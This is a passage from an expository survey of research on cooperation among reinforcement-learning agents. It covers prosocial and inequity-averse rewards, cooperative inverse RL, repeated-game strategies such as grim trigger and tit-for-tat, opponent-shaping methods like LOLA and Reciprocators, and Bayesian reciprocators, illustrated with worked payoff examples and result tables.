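Peysakhovich and Lerer tested prosocial reward in the Stag Hunt, where two players each choose whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or forage safely alone. Each gets 2 if both hunt and 1 for foraging. The researchers varied how badly a player does by hunting alone.

Suppose a player who hunts alone gets −2. A selfish player hunts only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to hunt. A player with a p of 0.5 also counts the harm of leaving the other to hunt alone, which lowers its threshold to 37.5%. As the players learn from each other's choices, a lower threshold makes it more likely that both end up hunting.

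Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in two-player Stag Hunts, making one player prosocial enough will lead both to hunt. In their simulations, pairs with one prosocial agent did almost as well as pairs with two. The prosocial agent also earned more in the long run, so even a designer who cared only about their own agent's reward could have a reason to make that agent care about its partner's.

Making agents prosocial helped less in larger groups. It still helped greatly when five agents formed a star and the prosocial agent was in the centre, playing against each of the others. But when every agent played against every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In another five-agent game, effort reduced each agent's own reward, while the return depended on the lowest effort in the group. Even when all five agents were prosocial, they coordinated poorly in this game, so valuing others'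 reward was not sufficient for cooperation.

The Stag Hunt can't show that caring is necessary either. Two selfish players who are both hunting have no reason to stop, since a player who stopped would get a reward of 1 instead of 2. Of the two motives for defecting, fear and greed, only fear applies in this game. The prosocial agent helps the pair find an outcome that self-interest alone can sustain.

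### Guilt and envy among learning agents

Hughes and colleagues tried inequity aversion in groups of five learning agents playing Clean Up, where somebody has to leave the orchard to clean, and a version of Commons Harvest, where agents have to leave apples unpicked. Agents collect rewards at different moments, so each agent compared running totals in which older rewards gradually faded. Every agent could see everyone's total. (Mohamed and colleagues design social preferences for agents that can't observe others' rewards.)

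Guilt worked well in Clean Up, where envy didn't help. An agent that was ahead could reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, which made more apples grow for the others, and groups ended up with two agents who consistently cleaned. In the harvesting game, guilt helped only a little, but envy helped a lot, even when only one agent in five was envious. The envious agent fined those who overharvested, and they learned to harvest less, though the group lost a great deal of reward to the fines.

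The harvesting result is hard to reconcile with the view that cooperation rests on valuing others' reward. An envious agent counts others' gains as losses whenever it has less reward than they do, yet its presence made the group conserve apples.

The guilt and envy penalties help partly because they give the agent an immediate signal, whereas the damage from overharvesting appears long after the act. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the signal, its benefit disappeared. An early signal about consequences need not come from concern for others.

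### Where the preference comes from

Hughes and colleagues also built a small version of the Dictator Game. Two agents occupied separate rooms, with all the apples in the left one. The agent on the left could press a button that sent its remaining apples to the right. Pressing it could only reduce that agent's own harvest, so selfish agents had no reason to do it. Agents with guilt pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents did.

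One objection is that the designers built in the generosity. They wrote a penalty for being ahead into the agent's objective, and the agent learned to avoid the penalty. The experiment shows that such a preference can produce unrepaid help, but it doesn't explain why an agent would have it. Hughes and colleagues make the same objection to training agents on their joint reward, which they say "assumes away" the individual altruism they want to explain.

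Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried to meet this difficulty by letting preferences evolve. They trained a population of 50 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or the harvesting game. Each agent learned from its own reward plus the output of a small neural network, which received everyone's recent rewards. Over time, the networks that did well were copied with random changes, so that a preference for or against others' rewards could spread without anyone writing it. The researchers compared several ways of doing this:

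- When each agent had its own network, selected by that agent's own reward, and groups formed at random, agents did no better in Clean Up than agents without a network. They did moderately better in the harvesting game.
- When cooperative agents played with other cooperative agents, the same kind of network led to high rewards. Grouping agents in this way without a network achieved nothing.
- When all five players used the same network, and the researchers selected networks by the group's total reward, random groups did about as well as the agents with hand-written inequity aversion.

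The shared networks evolved differently in the two games. Wang and colleagues think agents in Clean Up only needed to find others' rewards rewarding, while agents in the harvesting game needed a more complex preference to discourage overharvesting.

These results answer the objection only in part. The researchers didn't write the preferences themselves, but they supplied others' rewards as inputs to the networks. In the shared version, they also selected for the group's total reward, so a common reward still determined which preferences survived. The second arrangement is better evidence because selection used each agent's own reward. It shows that concern for others can increase an agent's own reward when agents with that concern mostly meet each other, but it relied on a reliable record of who had cooperated.

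Another approach is to estimate the preference from human data. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) does this for guilt, fitting a penalty of 1.118 for each unit of a partner's shortfall. This makes the agent a better model of a person, but does not explain how people came to feel guilt.

### Exploitation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with an α above 2/3 cooperates whatever its partner does. A selfish partner can take 5 in every round and leave it with nothing. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since guilt worked only when it was widespread in the group. Peysakhovich and Lerer give a similar warning about prosocial agents in social dilemmas. Wang's individual networks may have failed in random groups because of an evolutionary form of the same problem, in which an agent that cleans for strangers earns less than they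 do.

An agent can value others' reward and still refuse to be exploited. For example, an agent might count its partner's reward half as much as its own in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 8, 6, 3 and 0. If its partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 + 3 = 9 and defecting is worth 8, so it cooperates. If its partner defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so it defects. The agent gives the partner's reward the same weight in both cases, but by helping a defector it would give up more of its own reward (3 rather than 2) and add less to its partner's (5 rather than 6).

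To benefit from this, the agent has to predict what its partner will do. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) models players who meet once and know exactly how altruistic their partners are, so the same player can respond differently to different partners. This is a strong assumption to make about strangers. Also, if an agent values others' reward enough to help in every encounter without repayment, partners will sometimes be able to exploit it.

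Unconditional helpers can do well where others know their history. In the simulations of *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), in which language models played agents trying to survive, those that helped everyone and those that reciprocated had the most stable survival rates. Selfish agents did badly in every setting, and when resources were scarce they sometimes attacked one another. Agents that helped everyone quickly gained a settled reputation because others could not misread their behavior. However, a reputation benefits the agent that has it, so these results are also consistent with the view that cooperation rests on self-interest.

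### Groups of altruists

Even if every agent in a group puts others first, some agents still have to eat the apples for the group to earn any reward. McKee and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained populations of 30 agents in Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a game in which apples grow in separate patches. In some populations every agent had the same target angle, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward per group, followed by an equality score from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

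| Population | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588; 0.90 | −10; 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666; 0.97 | 1; 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553; 0.29 | 564; 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764; 0.95 | 6; 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168; 0.76 | 1,939; 0.87 |

The purely altruistic populations earned far more than the selfish ones, but a few agents received most of the reward. Most agents worked for others, while a minority specialised in accepting what the majority produced, even though they preferred to give. In the mixed populations with an average of 75°, reward was spread much more evenly, and the total in Clean Up was over three times as high.

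The agents with a target of 45° achieved almost nothing in Clean Up, possibly because their formula penalises only unequal rewards, and rewards can be equal when every agent earns very little. The comparison may also be a little unfair to them, because McKee and colleagues chose the penalty size that worked best in tests with altruistic populations.

McKee and colleagues attribute much of the mixed populations' success to diversity. Their evidence for this is weaker than the totals suggest, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, mixing made little difference to the total. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median reward in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but they found no significant effect of this kind in Clean Up.

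Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism and fairness in one formula. They use "social value orientation" for a plain weighted sum, unlike McKee and colleagues, and then add a fairness setting, ρ (rho):

U = (s × ownᵖ + (1 − s) × other'sᵖ)^(1/ρ), with each exponent p here standing for ρ

The share s is the weight on the agent's own reward. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and lower values of ρ favour more equal outcomes. With s and ρ both at 0.5, the four outcomes in the earlier table score 2.5, 6, 8.7 and 5. This agent dislikes getting 10 while the other gets nothing even more than the prosocial agent does. But it welcomes a gain for the other that leaves its own reward unchanged, and would not give up reward to prevent it. The formula also allows for the moderate gifts that people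 make in the Dictator Game. An agent with an s of 0.6 and a ρ of 0.5 would give away about 31%.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Clean Up with s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so each agent weighted its partner's reward more than its own. In a hard version, cleaning failed half the time. They ran ten trials of each method and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

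| Agents' objective | Trials in which both cleaned (hard version) | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

When both agents received the average of their rewards, their interests were identical, yet only one agent cleaned in every trial. In further tests, stronger altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, while stronger fairness divided the work more equally without changing the total much. In the normal version, both agents cleaned in six of ten trials with the combined preference and in none with the average reward.

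With only two agents, the test poses a milder dilemma than a group of five or seven would, since even selfish pairs always produced one cleaner. The combined preference also earned the most in a harvesting game, at 0.72 per step against 0.58 for the average reward, but that comparison used a single random starting point. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) examines a similar combination, a fairness objective at several levels of altruism, also in Clean Up.

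### Machines that pursue a person's reward

When the aim is to build a helpful machine, it is a weak objection that designers built the cooperation in, because that is their job. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot share the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible functions and learns from what the human does.

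The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, though its estimate of what that involves changes. If it sees her reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee rather than copy her desire and want coffee itself.

In one example, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of her preferences would learn from this only that she prefers paperclips, and its best guess would be that a paperclip is worth 0.75. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the robot would take one of each as a sign that she values them about equally, she does better to make that, even though it is worth 0.04 less to her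 than two paperclips. A shared reward thus gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither has to be added as a separate goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern of teaching and learning in larger problems.

Because both players have the same reward, this game can't test whether cooperation requires sharing one. The robot has no competing interest to give up, and its only obstacle is that it doesn't know the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this setup with economists' models of employers and employees, in which employees have desires of their own. The sharing is also one-way, since the human's reward needn't include anything that benefits the robot.

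Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes to make language models kind by giving them a motive to maximise another individual's reward. This motive would be added to their ordinary training, which rewards responses that people approve of. The model can't observe the other's reward, so it estimates that reward from its own. It writes a reply, predicts how the other person will respond, swaps the names in the conversation, and trains on the reward it would have received in that person's place.

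Hewson's definition fits unrepaid help well because it does not mention a return. However, Hewson proposes the method without testing it in an experiment. The method also assumes that the other person wants what the model wants, which Hewson admits will be far from true. A model that liked coffee would bring coffee to a tea drinker, whereas the robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would try to find out what the person drinks. Hewson also notes that the model considers only the person it is talking to. If that person asks for help in harming someone outside the conversation, the model has a motive to help, just as A had a motive to harm C once it shared its reward with B.

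## The view that self-interest is enough

A baker who sells a stale loaf as fresh makes one more sale today but may lose a customer for years. So she has a reason to be honest even if she doesn't care about her customers. People who think self-interest is enough for cooperation build on cases like this. When agents meet again, or when others hear how they behaved, how an agent treats others affects its later reward. Cooperating can then be the best way to raise that reward, even without a contract, a gift or any concern for how others do.

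### When cooperation pays in a repeated game

Suppose A and B repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and no known last round. A values a reward in the next round at γ (gamma) times the same reward now, a reward in the round after that at γ² times, and so on. The weight γ can reflect impatience, the chance that the game will end, or both. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, γ is at most 0.9.

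Suppose also that B plays grim trigger, which means that B cooperates until A defects once and then defects for ever. If A always cooperates, its total is

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

If A defects now, it gets 5. From then on B always defects, so A does best to defect too and gets 1 per round:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good for A as defecting when 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. By defecting, A gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later round, and when γ is 0.5, the discounted later losses add up to exactly 2.

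A gives B's reward no weight in this calculation, but to cooperate in a single round it would need an α above 2/3, as shown earlier.

The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither can threaten to punish a defection in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Tit-for-tat and its rivals

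Under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, the program from the first section that copies its partner's last move, is milder, because a partner who defects once can restore cooperation by cooperating once while tit-for-tat retaliates. In our game, that partner gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating both times is at least as good if 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, so γ has to be at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat therefore deters only players who care more about the future than grim trigger requires.

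If two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on. Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this by cooperating if both players made the same move in the last round and defecting if they made different ones. After an accidental defection, both players defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out when such strategies are stable among learning agents. It uses the donation game, a simple Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Grim trigger needs γ above c/b, the condition derived above applied to these payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift needs γ above c/(b − c). The table compares their game, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, with ours.

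| Both players use | Weight needed, payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Weight needed, benefit 5 and cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | No weight below 1 is enough | 0.25 |

Win-stay, lose-shift fails in our game because a single round of mutual defection is too light a punishment. A player who defects gets 5 and then 1, which is the same total as two rounds of cooperation, but most of it comes sooner.

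The figures for tit-for-tat show only that neither player gains by being the first to defect. Geng and colleagues apply a stricter test, in which each move has to be the best one in every situation, including after a defection. Tit-for-tat fails this test. If your partner has just defected and also plays tit-for-tat, retaliating starts a long series of alternating defections, and a player who cares enough about the future does better by cooperating. A learner facing tit-for-tat therefore moves towards always cooperating, which gives other players no reason not to defect.

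### Reputation and partner choice

Agents who never meet the same partner twice can still have a reason to cooperate if others learn how they behaved. In another game that Geng and colleagues analyse, each agent has a good or bad reputation, which a partner can see with probability q. Agents cooperate with partners they believe to be good and defect against those they know to be bad. This strategy is stable if γq is greater than c/b. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, γ has to exceed 0.22 if partners see reputations 90% of the time and 0.5 if they see them 40% of the time. Below 20%, the strategy is unstable however patient the agents are.

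Whether self-interested agents cooperate depends heavily on how their community judges its members. The simplest rule labels everyone who cooperates good and everyone who defects bad, so an agent that refuses to help a known defector loses its good reputation. Better rules treat such a refusal as justified. Geng and colleagues examined eight of these better rules and found that all could sustain cooperation once γ exceeded c/b, provided agents could almost always see reputations.

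With partner choice, the victim leaves instead of retaliating. Suppose a cheat earns 5 in the round when it cheats, then 1 per round until it finds a new partner. If the search takes one round, a very patient cheat gets 5 + 1 = 6, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. If the search takes two rounds, it gets 7, compared with 9 from cooperating. If it finds a new victim at once, it can earn 5 every round. The freedom to leave therefore protects cooperators only where good partners are hard to replace or where potential partners know the cheat's reputation.

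### Good and bad equilibria

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If B always defects, A does best to defect too, however patient A is, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

There are many other equilibria. In our game, a player who always defects is sure of at least 1 per round. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, implies that if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than this can be an equilibrium, because each can threaten to defect forever if the other departs from the pattern. Suppose that B always cooperates, while A cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. The model leaves out resentment, so B considers only its own reward, and 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get if both always defected. B therefore keeps cooperating as long as both players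 have a γ of about 0.85 or more.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out that most games that are at all complex have infinitely many equilibria, some of them arbitrarily bad. The claim that self-interest is enough is therefore strongest as a claim about sustaining cooperation. It leaves open how selfish agents would reach a good equilibrium in the first place.

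### Why independent learners end in defection

Suppose A and B are independent learners and both start by choosing at random. A then averages 3 per round when it defects and 1.5 when it cooperates. B doesn't yet retaliate, so defecting doesn't lower A's later rewards, and training makes A defect more often. The same happens to B. By the time either might have learned to punish defection, both rarely cooperate, and an agent that tries cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1.

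In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) tested such a pair in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. The two learners averaged −1.98. Language models seem to have the same problem. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent training consistently led them to play greedily in social dilemmas.

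An independent learner treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings, although what the partner learns depends on how the first agent treats it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues built this into training in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA. Call A's policy θ₁, B's policy θ₂, and A's expected reward J₁. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise J₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead adjusts it to raise

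J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that B's next round of training will make to B's policy. This change depends on how A plays. If A retaliates against defection, B's training will push B towards cooperation, and A's retaliation gets the credit.

Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues write that the agents "learn to cooperate out of self-interest". LOLA has two well-known weaknesses. Each agent needs access to its partner's policy or a good model of it, and it assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn.

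### One update of a Reciprocator

Zhou and colleagues designed agents called Reciprocators, which need no model of how their partner learns. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has helped or harmed the partner. It measures each agent's help or harm against what would have happened on average if that agent had acted as usual.

Here is one update in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It counts only immediate rewards, although the full method also estimates effects on later rewards. Both agents have cooperated half the time so far, and the balance is 0.

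1. In the first round, the Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects. The Reciprocator gets 0. It would have averaged 1.5 if the partner had acted as usual, so the partner's influence on it is −1.5.
2. The partner gets 5. It would have averaged 3 if the Reciprocator had acted as usual, so the Reciprocator's influence on the partner is +2. The balance becomes −1.5 − 2 = −3.5.
3. In the second round, the partner cooperates and the Reciprocator defects. The partner gets 0 instead of an average of 1.5, an influence of −1.5.
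4. The Reciprocator receives an extra reward equal to the old balance times its new influence: −3.5 × −1.5 = 5.25. If it had cooperated, the extra reward would have been −5.25.
5. The partner's cooperation in this round was worth 2 to the Reciprocator. The balance therefore changes by 2 + 1.5 and returns to 0, and the score is settled.
6. After the episode, training adds the extra rewards to the ordinary ones and makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The Reciprocator becomes readier to retaliate when it is owed something and to return favours when it is in debt.

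The partner then learns to cooperate through its own training, because its defections now tend to be followed by losses and its cooperation by gains. The table gives some of the average rewards; mutual cooperation earns −1. MFOS is an older method in which agents practise beforehand on many simulations of their opponents' training.

| First agent and second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
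|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Two Reciprocators | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator and ordinary learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LOLA agent and ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| MFOS agent and ordinary learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| MFOS agent and Reciprocator | −0.98 | −1.06 |

The MFOS agent exploited an ordinary learner heavily but gained little from a Reciprocator. Reciprocators also did well in Coins, a grid game where an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but taking one of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2. Pairs of Reciprocators learned to leave each other's coins alone and scored about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for LOLA agents that had to model their opponents.

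A Reciprocator is probably not self-interested, because its extra reward depends on how its actions affect its partner's reward, which gives it a social preference. The balance works like the weight α from earlier sections, positive towards a partner that has been generous and negative towards one that has not. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when both agents have the extra reward, one could argue that the dilemma has become a cooperative game. They reply that the reward encourages an agent to shape its partner's behaviour and does not favour cooperation for its own sake. The fairest evidence for the self-interest view is the mixed pair, in which the ordinary learner has no social preference and cooperates because its partner makes cooperation more rewarding.

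### Cooperation from mutual extortion

Meulemans and colleagues kept their agents' rewards purely selfish and changed how far ahead the agents look. Their learning-aware agents play a long series of games against the same partner and remember all of them, so they can observe the partner learning between games. The partner plays several games in parallel and updates its policy once from the whole batch. Training credits each of a learning-aware agent's actions with the reward that follows in the same game and the reward in all later games across the batch.

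Suppose that defecting gains an agent 1 now but makes its partner a little less cooperative, which later costs the agent 0.2 in each of ten parallel games. An ordinary learner counts only the gain of 1. An agent that counted the later loss in just one game would get 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and still learn to defect. An agent that counts the loss in all ten gets 1 − 2 = −1 and learns not to defect. When the researchers stopped adding up the effects across the batch of games, the whole group ended up defecting.

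The selfish, learning-aware agents reached cooperation through extortion. Against ordinary learners, they rewarded a partner just enough to keep it cooperating and took most of the gain. When two extortioners met, each pressured the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. Groups of only learning-aware agents, however, kept defecting. The agents needed some ordinary learners in the group because they had to watch others learn to discover that their own conduct changed how others behaved.

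The same analysis explains why LOLA works. A LOLA agent that looks only a few training steps ahead predicts a partner still much like the real one, which is also an extortioner, and pairs of such agents cooperate. If the agents look many steps ahead, each predicts a partner that has had time to give in to extortion, so they try to extort each other and both do badly.

In a two-player version of Clean Up, learning-aware agents earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, shared the cleaning more fairly, and fired at each other less. They still exploited ordinary learners, which did more of the cleaning, but those learners earned more against them than against agents trained with the earlier methods.

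A follow-up suggests that agents don't need special machinery for this. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained ordinary selfish learners that could remember the whole 100-round game. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with random strategies. It wasn't told which kind it faced, so it had to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt during play. An agent that adapts can be extorted, so the learners again pressured each other, and they came to cooperate. When the researchers told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the simple opponents, the agents defected.

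Selfish agents can use such influence to help other agents or harm them. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models learned to steer other models towards mutual benefit in some games and to exploit them in others.

### When ordinary learners find cooperation

Geng and colleagues give the most general account of when self-interested learners come to cooperate. They prove that a pattern of play is stable under two standard learning methods if each move is strictly the best one for the agent making it, counting later rewards. For each of several mechanisms, this gives a condition on how much agents care about the future.

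One of these mechanisms requires no knowledge of the partner. In a two-state version of the donation game, cooperating gives the other player 5 when the environment is healthy and 2 when it is degraded, and always reduces the cooperator's own reward by 1. Any defection degrades the environment, and only mutual cooperation restores it. Agents learn to cooperate in both states if the discount factor γ is above 1/(5 − 2), or about 0.33, because defecting lowers the benefits they can receive later. In larger groups, each agent has less effect on the environment. With the values used in one simulation, the condition for cooperation holds only in groups of up to four, and cooperation became less common as groups grew.

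Their simulations began with agents that defected and gave the next round a weight of 0.999. In the repeated game, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the agents moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Mutual defection was stable here too, as in the earlier result that independent learners end in defection. The agents escaped it because they learned from small random samples of experience, and chance sometimes made cooperation look good for long enough to take hold. In a separate test with a Stag Hunt, agents escaped defection faster with smaller samples and stayed in it with larger ones. Whether selfish learners cooperate can thus depend on sample size, a technical setting unrelated to their interests.

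In the same analysis, some agents with optimistic starting estimates cooperate most of the time even in a one-shot game, where defecting always gives a higher payoff. They try alternatives too rarely to correct their estimates. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this cooperation disappears once agents choose at random more than about 29% of the time. An experimenter who saw only the high rate of cooperation might mistake this failure to learn for foresight or goodwill.

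### Help that nobody sees

Reciprocity, reputation and partner choice all require somebody to notice who helped. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, removed this condition. Two agents in a small grid world each have a locked door, and they share one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get another 1 if both doors are open. For that to happen, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Agents see only the squares around them, and one that finds the key can't tell whether the other left it there.

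An agent loses nothing by leaving the key, and the agents share the larger reward. But with all nine learning methods the researchers first tried, agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When each agent had a record of its own last action, the simplest method succeeded far more often than chance, though unreliably. A correction based on how an agent's own learning affects the shared reward made the results steadier. Two versions of LOLA had typical success rates similar to those of the corrected agents but were less stable.

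Because the task includes a shared reward, it can't show whether self-interest alone is enough for cooperation. It does show how much reciprocity depends on information. An agent can't return a favour it can't see, and these agents had trouble learning that their own favours had benefited them.

### An agent that infers motives

Suppose a colleague refuses to help you. She may be selfish, or she may be responding to your own refusal last week. Tit-for-tat treats both cases alike. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that tries to tell them apart. It maximises

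U = own reward + Σ (other's reward × belief that the other is the same type)

The agent therefore weights another agent's reward by α, its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the other agent also values fellow cooperators in this way.

Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator who can pay 1 to give Alice 3. He helps if he thinks the probability that Alice is like him is above 1/3. He starts at 0.5, with 0.25 each on her being selfish or a pure altruist, so he is willing to help. If Alice then moves first and keeps her money, Bob reasons that only a selfish player would do so on purpose. Allowing for a 2.5% rate of accidents, his belief that she is like him falls to about 0.02, and he stops helping. If Bob had refused first, her refusal could have been fair retaliation, and he would judge her much less harshly.

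The researchers placed these agents in simulated populations with selfish and altruistic ones and let each type spread according to the payoffs it earned. No two interactions had the same payoffs. Selfish agents won when pairs interacted fewer than three times, and Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs interacted three or more times. With nine interactions, they won as long as accidents happened less than 30% of the time. They also did well when no pair met twice, if others could usually observe what happened. But selfish agents won if observers misread at least 7.5% of actions.

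These agents do not have self-interested goals, and their decision rule ignores future repayment. A Bayesian Reciprocator sure of its partner would pay 1 to give 3 in a last, secret encounter, where a purely selfish agent would keep its money. Self-interest plays its part through selection, as the type spreads because its members earn more. The result therefore supports a compromise in which competition for individual reward can favour agents that place a real but conditional value on others' reward.

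The condition is narrow. A Bayesian Reciprocator, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call a "parochial cooperator", values only its own type. Once it recognises a pure altruist, which helps even selfish agents, it gives that altruist's reward almost no weight, so it accepts the altruist's help but has almost no reason of its own to return it.

### A strategy or a disposition?

Critics object that cooperation of this sort is only a strategy. Suppose an agent with a γ of 0.6 faces a grim-trigger partner. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it cooperates, because 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5. If the reward for a lone defector rises from 5 to 9, the threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75 and the same agent defects. It gives no weight to its partner's reward in either case. A cooperative disposition is supposed to hold across partners and situations, but this agent cooperates only when that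 serves its own reward.

The best reply separates how an agent came to cooperate from what it does now. An agent trained to play win-stay, lose-shift does not recalculate its interests in every round. It responds to the last moves, and unless someone retrains it, it will do the same when the temptation to defect grows or the game is about to end. Ben, who takes his turn at clearing the lane wherever he lives, may have learned the habit because it benefited him. If he now follows it without checking whether it still does, he has a stable disposition to reciprocate. A disposition can be conditional, since we don't call a person unfriendly for avoiding someone who has robbed them.

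The reply is sound, but not every agent in these experiments can use it. The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperate with their equals and extort weaker partners, so their cooperation depends on whether the partner can resist. The Reciprocators of Zhou and colleagues sometimes exploited their partners too. When an ordinary learner became predictably cooperative, the balance shrank towards zero, and the Reciprocator followed its selfish reward and exploited the learner until the learner began to defect again. In one simulation by Geng and colleagues, agents that learned to choose among whole strategies kept cycling among generous cooperation, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat, yet the rate of cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout.

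Bayesian Reciprocators are the agents most plausibly described as having a disposition to reciprocate, because they apply one rule even to games they have never seen, but they also value their partners' reward. A habit of reciprocity without that concern can still be dependable among agents who can return favours. It gives an agent no reason to help partners who can never do so, unless the habit carries over to them by mistake.

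## The view that agents need no access to others' rewards

Most of the agents described so far that cared about others could read the others' rewards directly, which people can't do. A host who doesn't know what her guest likes can cook something she would enjoy herself, or put out several dishes and let him choose. Researchers have built agents that work in each of these ways, and some cooperate about as well as agents that can see everyone's rewards.

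Agents using either method still care about others, as the host still wants her guest to eat well. The methods show how an agent can act on that concern without knowing how rewarding things are for anyone else.

### Judging others by one's own reward

Mohamed and colleagues call the first method self-reference. An agent learns from experience what it finds rewarding, watches what happens to another agent, and estimates what it would have earned in that agent's place. During training, each agent gets a record of what every agent observed and did, but sees only its own rewards. (This is still more than a person gets, since it includes the view through other agents' eyes.) The method has five steps:

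1. The agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It also keeps practising on past steps that brought it a reward or a loss. Without this, an agent that settled into cleaning the river might forget what an apple is worth.
2. It applies the model to what the other agents observed and did. In these games each agent sees the world from its own position, so another agent's record of eating an apple looks much like its own.
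3. It keeps a running total of estimated rewards for each agent, in which older rewards gradually fade. In some versions it adds a look-ahead, the reward that it would expect to earn from now on in the other agent's position.
4. It feeds these totals into a social preference. The researchers tried inequity aversion, social value orientation and plain benevolence, which adds the others' average to the agent's own reward with some weight.
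5. It learns from the result. The preference can change the agent's reward, or it can leave the reward alone and change the policy update, so that training gives the agent's actions credit for what happened to the others.

Escape Room shows why this can work. Suppose two of five agents are at the lever, two are waiting at the door, and the fifth is deciding what to do. It knows from its own past exits that leaving gives a reward of 10. If it pulls the lever, it loses 1, and it estimates that two others gain 10 and two lose 1, for an average of 4.5. If it stays put, it gets 0 and the others average −0.5. A benevolent agent that gives the others' average a weight of 1 pulls the lever, because −1 + 4.5 = 3.5 is more than −0.5, while a selfish agent stays put because it counts only its own reward and prefers 0 to −1.

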